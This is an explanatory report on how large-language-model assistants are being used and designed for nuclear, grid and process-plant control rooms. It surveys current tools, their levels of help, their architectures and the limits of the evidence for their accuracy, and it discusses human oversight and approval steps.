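# Language model copilots in control rooms and safety-critical operations

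## What does a control room operator do, and where could a language model help?

A control room is where a small crew of operators runs a large physical process, such as a power grid, a nuclear reactor or a chemical plant. The operators watch displays, respond to alarms, follow written procedures and send commands to equipment that may be in the next building or hundreds of kilometres away. In the last few years, companies and laboratories have begun to offer them assistants built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Such an assistant, or copilot, informs or advises the operator, who still makes the decisions. Medical devices raise similar questions, with a clinician as the operator.

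### The control loop

Most control in a plant happens without an operator. For example, a sensor measures the water level in a tank, and a controller compares the reading with the level set by engineers, then opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference, called the error. This is usually a PID controller, whose output depends on the current error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. Many such loops, together with the screens and networks that connect them, make up the control system. Engineers call this kind of hardware and software operational technology, to distinguish it from office computing.

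A separate layer provides automatic protection. When a measurement such as pressure or level crosses a fixed limit, the protection system shuts the process down, whatever the operator is doing. On a power grid, relays do the same job by disconnecting a faulty line. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) lists the traditional ways of making this layer dependable: different kinds of equipment for the same function, analogue backup, and mathematical methods for checking the logic. Bye, who works on the Halden research project on nuclear control rooms in Norway, does not think the layer is ready for AI.

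Operators close the outermost control loop. Bye defines a control loop as every function that directly influences the state of the plant in real time, including the functions people perform. By that definition, a copilot that advises an operator during a disturbance is inside the loop, even if it can't control any equipment directly.

### A disturbance at Columbia

At 2:49 a.m. on 12 February 2026, the Columbia Generating Station, a boiling-water reactor in Washington State, was at full power when it lost both recirculation pumps, which drive water through the reactor core. Instruments showed abnormal values in the pump drives. The operators tripped the reactor by hand, which pushes the control rods in and stops the chain reaction. The utility's account appears in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for February 17, 2026*.

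The crew needed to know only that both pumps were out to justify a shutdown. *Columbia Generating Station back online* (Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business, 2026) reports that technicians later traced the problem to a small failed electrical filter in the glycol system that cools the drives. The local radio station KPQ reported the utility's statement that the plant would have shut down automatically if nobody had acted, so not everything depended on the crew's speed.

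A reactor goes on producing heat after a trip, so the operators still had work to do. After resetting the trip signal, they noticed that the feed pumps, which return water to the reactor, were running erratically under the inner loop's automatic control. The water level fell below 13 inches on the plant's scale, and the protection layer set off a second trip signal. The operators switched the feed pumps to manual, brought the level back above 13 inches and confirmed that it was stable. They then reset the signal again and raised the level further, so that water would circulate through the core without pumps. Neither the inner loop nor the protection layer could have done this recovery work. The utility notified the NRC 3 hours and 36 minutes after the trip, under a rule that allows four hours.

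Written procedures, including emergency operating procedures for serious disturbances, prescribe much of what a crew does after a trip. A crew can still miss a step with the right procedure open. NRC inspectors found that during an earlier shutdown at Columbia, in December 2016, the crew did not trip the main generator, which step 6.2.9 of the "Reactor Scram" procedure required. The crew also started a steam-driven emergency water pump without first opening a valve that its quick-reference card called for. The pump oversped and stopped, and someone had to reset it at the pump.

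### Crews and alarms

In a US nuclear control room, reactor operators work the panels, senior reactor operators direct them, and a shift manager is in charge of the whole shift. Other operators walk the plant and report what they find. The NRC licenses each reactor operator and senior reactor operator individually after examinations. Grid operators in North America hold certificates from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and chemical companies mostly train and qualify their own operators.

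A control room crew's work depends partly on who speaks, who checks and who may object. At the South Texas Project in June 2026, more than four hours after an automatic trip, operators let the water level in a steam generator fall below 20%, and the backup feedwater system had an unplanned start. The corrective actions in STP Nuclear Operating Company's *Unplanned Automatic Reactor Trip and Turbine Trip* (2026) include coaching shift managers and senior reactor operators to direct the crew through complex transients, hold people to their roles and encourage colleagues to challenge them. A copilot adds another source of advice for the crew, but it has no licence and no fixed place in the chain of command.

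Alarms are the main thing that prompts the crew to act. An industry standard, ISA-18.2, defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a response", according to Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard*. A message that needs no response is therefore not an alarm, though many plants have configured such messages as alarms. The ISA, the automation society behind the standard, considers fewer than six alarms an hour comfortable and about twelve the manageable maximum, though it acknowledges that not everyone agrees with these numbers. It also mentions plants that average over 1,000 an hour.

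In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The safety consultancy exida gives ten or more in ten minutes as an example, and the trade magazine Chemical Engineering says that floods of hundreds per ten minutes, lasting hours, are common. Operators then miss important alarms and lose situation awareness, their grasp of what the process is doing, why, and what it will do next. A standard case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists among the failings a valve that was shut while the control system showed it open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and more alarms than operators could respond to well. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

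A language model could filter alarms, which Bye suggests as an add-on to the operators' own analysis. But Bye also reports that operators often read a burst of alarms as a pattern, to get a picture of the whole plant, so a filter that removes clutter may also remove some of that pattern.

### How experienced operators decide

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the best-known account of this kind of judgement, recognition-primed decision making, from interviews with fire commanders in the 1980s. *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 2008) describes how people with long experience match a situation to patterns they have learned. From a match, they know which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are plausible and which action is typical. The expert then imagines taking that action in the present situation, and does so if it would work. If it would almost work, the expert adapts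 it or considers the next most typical action, and stops at the first that will do. If events don't go as expected, the expert reassesses the situation.

Klein found this strategy in roughly 80 to 90% of the decisions that the commanders described. The commanders were recalling fires, which differ from control room events, though researchers in the same tradition have also studied nuclear operators. In a plant with detailed procedures, recognition probably matters most when the crew decides what is happening and which procedure applies. Klein also warns that older decision aids, which had people list options and score them against each other, did not improve decisions and that people in the field found them cumbersome. A copilot that answers an alarm with a ranked table of seven options may have the same problems.

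Pattern matching sometimes produces the wrong match, as Klein acknowledges. At South Texas, the trouble began with fire alarms and water spraying at a main transformer. An operator checked, saw neither smoke nor fire, judged the activation false, and shut off the water. Five minutes later the transformers locked out and the reactor tripped. Before dawn, maintenance staff found a short in the transformer's heat-sensing wire, which indicated "a true thermal condition or fire" from the time of the first alarm. The company's August report still describes the spray as spurious and leaves the cause to a later supplement, so the operator may have been right. A copilot given the operator's observation would also have had good reason to conclude that the activation was false.

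The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation that works for utilities, divides the job more simply in *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025). Operators and planners make sense of alarms, trends, guidelines and reports; make decisions from forecasts, simulations and estimates of risk; and act, for example by dispatching power or writing reports. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since recognition covers most of the sense-making and mental simulation covers much of the decision-making. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a talk from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, Kroposki draws Klein's model as a sequence for grid operators: alarm, similar past case, simulation, operating instruction, control. The sequence includes places for AI and for a digital twin, a computer model of the grid on which operators can test an action before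 taking it.

### What a language model is, and five levels of help

A large language model is a program that builds an answer by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, given the text so far. Developers fit its billions of internal numbers to an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions. This gives it broad knowledge and good prose, but a probable sentence can still be false. For example, the training text contains little about the valve numbers of one particular plant, but the model can still write a plausible sentence that includes a valve number, and the calculation itself does not check that number against the plant.

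Hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no basis in the sources or data. At a 2026 panel, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gave examples of models that make up categories of grid data or return a database query in the wrong language despite clear instructions. Khuhro (2026) reports these examples in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, written for OATI, a company that sells such assistants. Developers try to limit the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, which first searches a document store and then gives the model the passages it finds.

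Bye contrasts AI engineers who talk about 94% correct answers with nuclear process control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. The comparison is rough, since a wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. But with six wrong answers in a hundred, operators would still need to keep checking, and people tend to check less when an aid is mostly reliable, which is known as automation bias.

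The help on offer falls into five levels, by how much of the operator's work the copilot takes over.

| Level | What the copilot does | What it might have done at Columbia | What the operator can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding documents | Returns the procedure, drawing or past report that bears on a question | Bring up the instructions for manual feed pump control | The document itself |
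| 2. Summarising alarms and data | Condenses many signals into a short account | Group the pump-drive alarms under one heading | The full alarm list and the instruments |
| 3. Diagnosing | Names a probable cause | Suggest lost cooling to the pump drives | Further readings, or a colleague in the plant |
| 4. Recommending an action | Proposes the next step | Advise switching the feed pumps to manual | The procedure and the crew's own judgement |
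| 5. Carrying it out | Sends the command, once the operator has approved it | Change the pump speed | The plant's response, after the fact |

Checking the output gets harder down the table, though not evenly. A wrong document is easy to spot if the operator reads it, but a summary that leaves out the one alarm that mattered looks just like a good summary, and the operator has to go back through the alarm flood to find the omission. The difference between levels 4 and 5 can also be small. Kroposki shows a design in which an alarm tool proposes re-running a power-flow calculation or changing generator output, and the operator answers Y or N. Without any approval step, the system would be automation rather than a copilot, and Bye concludes that AI should not act in the control loop without human oversight.

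The risk also depends on where the model is used. Engineers already use language models to search years of event reports at their desks, with time to think about the results, and Bye sees little for a regulator to worry about there. If the same search supported an online adviser to the control room, Bye would treat it as part of the control loop. It would then need both verification, which checks whether the system meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks whether it works for its users in their real task. A copilot that returns the correct page every time could pass verification but fail validation because a crew in an alarm flood has no hands free to type a question. Bye argues that the same demands should apply whatever technology the system uses.

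### Why companies want the help

People wanted an assistant for operators before today's language models existed. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French grid company RTE wrote that operators faced more information, uncertainty, software applications and coordination, and that the existing style of supervision could not scale up any further.

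The California grid operator coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. In that role, according to Khuhro, it receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. About 3,000 outages are active at any time, and reviewing the requests takes analysts about 40 hours of work for each day of outages.

Experienced staff are retiring, and Khuhro describes operators as having less institutional knowledge to draw on than their predecessors had. Tuohy makes a slightly different complaint, that operators have less experience of new conditions. A copilot might pass on what a retired colleague wrote down, but it is less clear what it could pass on about a situation that no colleague ever faced.

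Operators also need to find information in documents. Emerson, which makes control systems, says in *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* that the time needed to find the right information is one of the greatest obstacles to a fast response, and that operators struggle even to come up with the right search terms. The claim is believable, although Emerson makes it to sell its own virtual adviser. It concerns level 1, where a mistake is easiest to catch.

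Kroposki, however, sees the greatest need for assistance in emergency operation, when the grid is in an abnormal state and the operator has to return it to normal. In *Control Room of the Future*, a talk from the same laboratory, Choi (2026) lists hurdles that include extreme cases the AI has not been trained on and confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of training.

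## Which assistants are already in use?

Companies have started with routine work rather than emergencies. The assistants in daily use mostly search documents for nuclear plant staff, and one in California analyses requests to take grid equipment out of service. These tasks fall under level 1 (finding documents) and level 2 (summarising data) of the five-level scale. Tools that name a cause (level 3) or propose an action (level 4) exist mainly as demonstrations and plans.

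In their announcements, companies tend to use "deployment" for production use, pilots, launches and signed contracts. A system is in production when staff use it in their ordinary work, and in a pilot when selected staff try it while the company decides whether to keep it. A launch or a signed contract doesn't show that a system has reached either stage.

### Nuclear plants

Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, was the first in the United States to install generative AI on site, according to its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) (*PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon*, Nuclear News, November 2024). The product, Neutron Enterprise, finds and summarises documents. It was made by Atomic Canyon, a startup in nearby San Luis Obispo, and runs on eight Nvidia processors at the plant, with no cloud connection, so that internal records stay on site.

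PG&E introduced its tool in stages. In April 2025, the first users could search only public regulatory documents, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used*. The company hoped to add the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of that year. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, called the tool a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker".

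According to Zawalick, staff were spending about 15,000 hours a year on searches, roughly the working time of seven or eight people. Zawalick told Business Insider (2026) about a valve repair that could not begin until a team had gathered the necessary documents. Gathering them would normally have taken about 180 days, but a team of the same size could do it in 40 with Neutron.

Both figures measure time, and neither shows whether the faster search finds the same documents. If the 40-day file lacks a drawing that the 180-day file would have contained, the repair team may not find out until work has started. PG&E could test this by running Neutron on an old job and comparing its list of documents with the original list.

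Trey Lauderdale, who founded Atomic Canyon, considers the risk low because a worker who doesn't find the answer can go back to the old way of searching. That is true when the search visibly fails, but a worker who gets five relevant reports has no reason to search again for a sixth that the tool missed. Summaries pose a similar problem because they can be wrong, as The Markup points out, though anyone who opens the original document will find it unchanged.

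The state-appointed Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee learned of the contract from the press. After fact-finding visits in December 2024 and January 2025, it called the plant's use of AI positive and raised no safety concerns. The tool did not yet have access to the plant's internal documents, so the committee had little to object to. Tamara Kneese of the nonprofit Data & Society accepted that AI could make document searches more efficient, but did not trust that its use at the plant would stop there.

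Atomic Canyon's next product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), serves the whole industry. The company launched it in August 2026 with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) and EPRI. These industry bodies chose Atomic Canyon through a competitive process, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists INPO as the sponsor and EPRI as the project manager. Constellation Energy, which has the largest US reactor fleet, is one of the technical contributors.

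World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes the two tools NIVA started with. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events by meaning as well as keyword, and the user can then ask questions about the results. For example, an engineer dealing with a leaking pump seal could find another plant's record of the same failure even if it uses different words. The answers include citations that the engineer can check.

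Plants tried the two assistants for six months before the launch, and Constellation was among the early users. Atomic Canyon says that NIVA takes nuclear AI "from pilot testing into everyday operational use". Constellation's senior vice president Frank Sturniolo was more cautious, saying that the company was "exploring" how AI tools could help employees find and apply expertise.

The accounts of the launch contain no accuracy figures from those six months. When Austin presented the project at an NRC symposium in March 2026, the title slide carried a warning that all the screenshots showed "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT". The same warning would be sensible on workers' screens too.

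The industry also lacked a standard way to measure accuracy. Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory agreed in September 2025 to develop a benchmark suite for language models and retrieval-augmented generation in nuclear work, according to an item that ran alongside Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*. The suite would be useful, but Atomic Canyon would be helping to design a test for its own product.

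A third tool, the Troubleshooting Assistant, would move NIVA up to level 3. A rather promotional article in Nuclear Engineering International describes how the tool would suggest where equipment may have failed and lead staff through the problem step by step. Austin's schedule listed the troubleshooting module for the second quarter of 2026, but in August it was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. This may be an ordinary software delay, but diagnosis is also harder to check than search. A citation can prove that a seal failed in a certain way at another plant, but the engineer's pump may have a different fault.

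Nuclearn, another startup that builds AI for the nuclear industry, competes with Atomic Canyon. Its products search a plant's records for earlier solutions to a problem and help staff file government paperwork faster. Cofounder Jerrold Vincent thinks "ChatGPT for nuclear" is not a bad first description. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer to integrate AI that year, and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article at length, including Nuclearn's count of more than 65 US partners. Not all of these partners are working plants; one is the reactor developer NuScale.

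Some utilities build their own assistants. At Southern Nuclear, which runs the Vogtle plant in Georgia, employees have used Microsoft Copilot to build agents, which are language models set up for particular tasks. One agent, in use since June 2025, searches the company's operating experience when a team is dealing with an equipment problem. The leader of Vogtle's employee safety programme developed another, which gives maintenance workers the relevant safety rules. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports more than 850 active Copilot users and thousands of documented uses. Burkett, who works in Southern Nuclear's external affairs department, mentions no wrong answers, but it is hard to believe there were none in thousands of uses.

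None of these tools runs a reactor. Spectrum wrote that Nuclearn's and NIVA's models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Some time after the Diablo Canyon announcement, an NRC spokesperson said in Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI; AI for Nuclear Power?* that the agency had received no requests to use AI "in NRC-regulated activities". A document tool can still affect the plant indirectly, because maintenance workers act on the information it gives them. If a planner copies a wrong torque value from a summary into a work order, a worker may tighten a bolt incorrectly.

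Lauderdale has become firmer about keeping AI out of decisions about plant operation. In 2025 there was "no way in hell" Lauderdale wanted AI running a nuclear plant "right now". IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Spectrum article, reports that by October 2026 Lauderdale did not expect AI to make those decisions in either the short or the long term. The Troubleshooting Assistant fits that position only if suggesting a diagnosis doesn't count as part of the decision. Bye would probably say it does count if operators used the assistant during a disturbance.

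### Outage reviews in California

The California Independent System Operator (ISO), the state's main grid operator, uses an assistant called Genie, from the software company OATI, to help with planned outages. The owners of power lines and generators ask to take equipment out of service, and the ISO has to work out whether the grid can run without it. An outage that is harmless by itself may cause an overload if a neighbouring line is out on the same day.

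California ISO staff went through the next day's outages at about six every evening, looking for keywords and calculating how each unavailable line or transformer might affect supply, according to Government Technology's *AI Gets Plugged Into Managing California's Electric Grid*. OATI's developers met more than 200 ISO staff to learn how they did this work, then divided it among several AI agents. Latitude Media described the main agents during the 2025 pilot. A keyword agent reads the outage requests and their free-text notes, using the ISO's own dictionary, and flags discrepancies. A similarity agent looks for past outages with the same equipment or location, and other agents write the nightly report.

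By July 2025, ISO staff were testing four agents one at a time. Abhimanyu Thakur, a vice president at OATI, said the company did not want to release one giant system and check its accuracy afterwards, "because AI systems can hallucinate". Separate tests should make it easier to identify which agent made a mistake. They can't catch every problem that arises when one agent uses another's output, so OATI also planned to test the agents together before adding them to the ISO's outage software.

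Khuhro, also of OATI, reported in 2026 that Genie was in production. Each night it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. Staff can also ask it for a procedure or circuit diagram and get it in seconds instead of minutes. A new map display shows the capacity margin in each area of the western grid that balances its own supply and demand.

The 40 hours for each day of outages are analysts' working time, about three and a half minutes for each of the day's 700 or so requests. The eight minutes are computing time, and the reviewers still have to read the report and decide. In 2025 Thakur named the total time staff spend on reviews as the first measure of success, and the ISO was working on a baseline for it. Khuhro gives the old review time but no new one, so it is unclear how many of the 40 hours Genie saves.

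The ISO has made more modest claims in its own publications. Mainzer (2025), the ISO's chief executive, calls the project a pilot in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* and reports no results there. Mainzer also called it a pilot in a *CEO report* to the board on 9 December 2025. An ISO employee, Gopakumar Gopinathan, presented the later production work at the 2026 panel, but the published figures come from OATI, which sells Genie.

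OATI published no error rate with them. An audience member asked the panel how to test for events that a model misses. The panellists recommended comparing its output with established methods, validating each use separately, and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence, but they gave no number. If Genie wrongly passed one request in 500, that would happen about once a night, and a reviewer would catch it only by looking closely at a request that Genie had not flagged. Thakur's case for Genie in 2025 was that "you only have to focus on the important parts", but reviewers who save time that way are less able to act as a second line of defence.

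Most of Genie's work is at levels 1 and 2 and happens the day before, when there is still time to correct mistakes. One agent works closer to real time, continuously monitoring critical outages and alerting staff when conditions change. Genie also makes recommendations, which is level 4, but reviewers can see the evidence for each one and make the final decision.

### Tools that suggest causes and actions

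EPRI's aLLarMa, a demonstration anyone can try online, shows what a more ambitious assistant could do in the electricity industry. It answers questions about alarms and grid data. A user might ask it to find voltage alarms, or "chattering" alarms that keep switching on and off, and get a table, an equipment diagram and a written explanation. Experts can choose a shorter explanation than novices get. In a slide deck from March, EPRI (2026) lists "Basic Suggested Actions" among the latest additions, which takes the tool from level 2 to level 4.

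EPRI also claims that guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", because the system keeps operational data separate from the language model. The slides include no test results for this claim, which is probably too strong. The model can't invent a row in a table that comes straight from a database, but it still writes the explanation, which is the part that matters for suggested actions, and it can give the wrong reason for a correct list of alarms. EPRI doesn't name a control room that uses aLLarMa, and laboratory prototypes such as eGridGPT are at a similar stage.

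Demonstrations outnumber production systems, and a lesson the California ISO drew from Genie may explain why. According to Khuhro, getting a model 80% of the way to being useful is the easy part, and most of the work lies in the last 20%. A demonstration can stop at 80%, but a production system must also handle unusual requests correctly, use current data and give staff a way to report errors.

In chemical plants and refineries, the makers of control systems are the obvious suppliers, since they already provide the operators' screens. Emerson's virtual adviser, for example, is at level 1, but it is meant for an operator at the console during a disturbance, who has much less time to check the answer than an engineer at Diablo Canyon. Emerson's marketing shows that the product exists, but to judge it, a buyer would want to know which plants use it, how many operators consult it during a shift,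 and how often it brings up the wrong page.

Nuclearn is also moving closer to the operators, though only in training, where mistakes are harmless. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) reports that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are adding AI to the simulators that nuclear operators train on. A simulator would be a good place to compare crews with and without an assistant, since instructors can repeat the same accident as often as they like.

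Idaho National Laboratory and Nvidia have the most ambitious plans. Their PROMETHEUS project aims to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026). This planned demonstration is weak evidence of what existing plants will do.

| System | Site or users | Level of help | Status | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron Enterprise | Diablo Canyon, California | 1 and 2 | In use; installed in stages from late 2024 | PG&E's estimate of 40 days instead of 180 for one document search |
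| NIVA, first two assistants | Open to the US reactor fleet; Constellation was an early user | 1 and 2 | Launched August 2026 after a six-month pilot | No accuracy figures in the launch accounts |
| NIVA Troubleshooting Assistant | None named | 3 | In development in August 2026; pilot planned | None yet |
| Nuclearn | More than 65 US partners, by its own count | 1, plus paperwork | In use | Number of partners |
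| Southern Nuclear's Copilot agents | Southern Nuclear's plants | 1 and 2 | In use; operating experience agent since June 2025 | More than 850 Copilot users; no accuracy figures |
| Genie | California ISO | 1 and 2, with some recommendations (4) | In production, according to OATI in 2026; the ISO called it a pilot in December 2025 | Over 500 requests analysed in under eight minutes a night; no error rate |
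| aLLarMa | Public website | 2 and 4 | Demonstration | No test results in EPRI's slides |
| Emerson's virtual adviser | Process plants | 1 | On sale | Supplier's description |
| PROMETHEUS | Idaho National Laboratory | Automation, beyond level 5 | Planned demonstration | None yet |

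## How are these assistants built?

A language model can't access a plant's procedures, sensor readings or calculation programs on its own, so developers use other software to connect it to them. The assistants differ mainly in which part of the work the model does. Most follow one of four designs, though a product can combine several, as the California ISO's Genie does.

| Design | Input | Output | Weak point |
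|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | A question, and passages from a document store | An answer with citations | The search may return an incomplete or outdated passage |
| Explained diagnosis | Sensor readings and a physical model of the plant | A named fault, with an explanation in plain words | The program can only name faults that engineers have modelled |
| Tool calling | A request for data or an analysis | Calculated results, with comments by the model | The model may choose the wrong calculation |
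| Simulated action | The state of the plant, and a goal | An action that has worked on a digital twin | The twin may behave differently from the plant |

### Document search

To prepare for retrieval-augmented generation, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an operator asks a question, the software converts the question the same way and picks the closest passages, which the model cites in its answer.

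Developers have the assistant search documents first partly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The version of GPT-4 used in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) accepted about 12 single-spaced pages. NERC's reliability standards alone ran to 1,926 pages, according to *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Newer models accept far more text, but a search still helps because the operator can open the cited passage.

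Developers can also train a model further on the documents. Choi and colleagues planned to train a model on general power engineering and then on the industry's rules. They would add each utility's logs and procedures through either further training or retrieval. Retrieval is easier to keep up to date, since a utility can replace a document without retraining the model. Grid companies have to keep such data on their own computers. Kroposki notes that NERC's security rules do not currently allow cloud services, so the laboratory uses models that can run on site, even on a laptop.

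RADIANT-LLM, a document assistant from Texas A&M University, searches the NRC's large collection of regulatory information. In Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026), a researcher, Liu, says the tool does the reading and retrieving, and "you just need to verify". Some mistakes are harder to catch than others. For example, a procedure may give a warning before step 4 and a valve number in step 9. If the software splits the text between them, the search can return step 9 without the warning. The answer will then cite a real page and give the right valve number, and the operator will learn of the warning only by reading the whole procedure.

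### Explained diagnosis

A language model can also explain a diagnosis that another program has made. Dave and colleagues, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, did this with PRO-AID, a diagnostic program that compares sensor readings with the laws of physics. They tested it on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. In one part of the loop, hot sodium flows past cooler sodium and warms it. If little heat escapes, the two streams should balance:

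residual = heat lost by the hot sodium − heat gained by the cool sodium

PRO-AID calculates both amounts from measured flows and temperatures. The difference between them, called the residual, stays close to zero when everything works. A large residual means a sensor or a component is faulty, but it doesn't show which one, because the equation uses readings from several sensors. PRO-AID therefore calculates several residuals, each from a slightly different set of readings. Every fault on its list disturbs a particular combination of residuals, called the fault's signature.

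In the test, the facility's staff added 10 °C to the reading of one temperature sensor, TC 117. About a minute later, residuals 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 had moved away from zero. The delay occurred because PRO-AID waits until a difference is too large to be measurement noise. A failure of TC 117 was the only fault on the list that matched this combination of residuals, so the diagnosis was correct.

After that, a layer of ordinary software, which Dave and colleagues call the symbolic engine, gave GPT-4 the list of sensors and possible faults, the connections between them, and PRO-AID's latest results. The operator could then ask GPT-4 questions. When Dave and colleagues asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 correctly replied that those faults would have disturbed different residuals. However, its list of the other faults skipped from F4 to F7, leaving out F5 without explanation.

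Another answer was right but badly argued. GPT-4 wrote that readings from TC 119, a healthy sensor, were "becoming less consistent over time", then concluded that the sensor was working normally. Yet it had treated a growing spread in the faulty sensor's readings as a sign of a possible fault. The relevant difference may be that the faulty sensor changed suddenly and the healthy one gradually, but GPT-4 didn't explain this. An operator who compared the two answers could reasonably distrust both.

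PRO-AID separates the diagnosis from the language model's writing, which is an advantage. In Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, the Argonne team says that the symbolic engine limits what the model can say, "which acts to eliminate hallucinations". But the published test covers only one artificial fault in one loop and includes no count of wrong explanations. PRO-AID also depends on its list of faults, so a fault that nobody modelled may match no signature, or match that of something else.

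Building the physical model takes engineers a lot of work. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a way to reduce that work and demonstrates it on a nuclear system. Language models help turn the plant's documents into a knowledge graph, a network of components and the ways they can fail, which the operator then queries. However, a connection missing from the graph would affect every later diagnosis that depends on it.

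### Tool calling

In a tool-calling design, developers give the model a list of programs and describe what each one does and what inputs it needs. The model writes a short structured request, such as the name of a program and a date. Ordinary software runs the program and returns the result, and the model writes an answer or requests another program.

The main reason for this design is that language models can get calculations wrong. A slide from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL, 2025), now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, shows how easily a wrong number can go unnoticed. Its sample answer states that the power on a transmission path with a rating of 3,675 MW "can increase to 1,224 MW from 2,453 MW". It should say that the power can increase *by* 1,222 MW. It is unclear whether a model or a person wrote the answer. The 2 MW error hardly matters here, but a program that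 did the subtraction would have avoided it.

One example is eGridGPT, a laboratory's planned assistant for power grid operators. As Choi and colleagues describe it, the operator asks a question while live grid data stream in, and the model drafts several suggestions. A digital twin of the grid simulates each suggestion, and the system discards any that would cause a serious disruption, for example by disconnecting critical lines. The operator can add a complication, such as a failed communication link, and rerun the simulations. The final list includes only the suggestions that pass, and the operator decides what to do.

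Choi and colleagues tested a much smaller task. Grid companies keep one computer model of the grid for operations and another for planning, often with different names for the same equipment. A small language model, Mistral 7B, matched the names within a minute, a job that takes staff several weeks. A simulation with the converted grid model gave results very close to those from the operations model. These results are not evidence that eGridGPT would give good advice in an emergency.

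SEA-IT, a more recent tool based on eGridGPT, deals with alarms. Kroposki gives 1,000 an hour as an example of the volume it should handle. When the operator asks it to check the alarms and run simulations, SEA-IT searches the alarm database and the operating instructions, adds what it finds to the question, and calls other programs for the calculations. In Kroposki's example, lines at many substations appear to be down and no measurements are arriving, so SEA-IT suggests restarting the data link. It also warns of a possible energy emergency and shows the NERC procedure for it. A mistake in either the search or the calls to other programs could lead to a bad suggestion.

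*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an assistant developed at Argonne and built around two kinds of calculation. Optimal power flow finds the cheapest way to run the generators without exceeding the limits of the equipment. Contingency analysis removes each line or transformer in turn and calculates whether the rest of the grid could handle the loss. Jin and colleagues tried the assistant with several language models on a standard test grid with 118 connection points, and every model completed the power-flow task each time.

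The models' answers differed more on which line failures would be the most dangerous. Five of the six listed the same five lines and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini replaced one of the lines and reported 165%. Calculation programs produce the overload figures, but the language model weighs them to rank the lines. Kim says in *GridMind*, an Argonne National Laboratory feature story, that "all numerical results and recommendations come from trusted, tested tools". That is too strong for the recommendations, which depend partly on the model's ranking.

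The calculations can be wrong as well. In a sample run on the same test grid, customers needed 4,242 MW but the generators produced 3,868 MW. GridMind reported the 374 MW gap and advised the user to check it. Even so, its automatic check gave the solution 7.2 out of 10, and the program went on to analyse 186 possible failures and recommend new equipment. This run found no overloaded lines, although the comparison of models had found overloads of at least 137%. The two results could rest on different settings, but even though the assistant copied both sets of numbers correctly, an operator would still need to know which to believe.

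RTE, the French grid company, has connected language models to the simulation software that its engineers use. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe 34 tools for tasks such as loading a network and calculating its power flows. They want the available tools to depend on the user's job, so that planners could change the network's structure but operations staff could not. One tool saves a study as an ordinary program, which an engineer can read and rerun without the language model. In early tests on full-size French grids, the assistant completed a multi-step contingency analysis, but Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often it succeeds.

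### A worked example: the Greek grid

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested tool calling more thoroughly, on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The twin has 35 connection points and 46 lines, and uses real measurements of power and weather. Between the language model and the twin is a layer of ordinary software that enforces four rules:

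- Only nine approved tools can run.
- A request can take no more than five steps.
- No tool with side effects runs without the operator's approval.
- Every number in the answer's list of results comes from a calculation or from the inputs to it.

Suppose an operator asks for yesterday's highest electricity demand. The system would work as follows:

1. The model writes a request that names a data tool, the demand series and yesterday's date.
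2. The layer checks that the tool is on the list and that the date is valid.
3. The layer checks whether the tool has side effects. Looking up data has none, so the tool runs. A line-outage simulation or a new forecast would wait for the operator's approval.
4. Ordinary software finds the maximum and labels it, for example as F1, with its unit and time.
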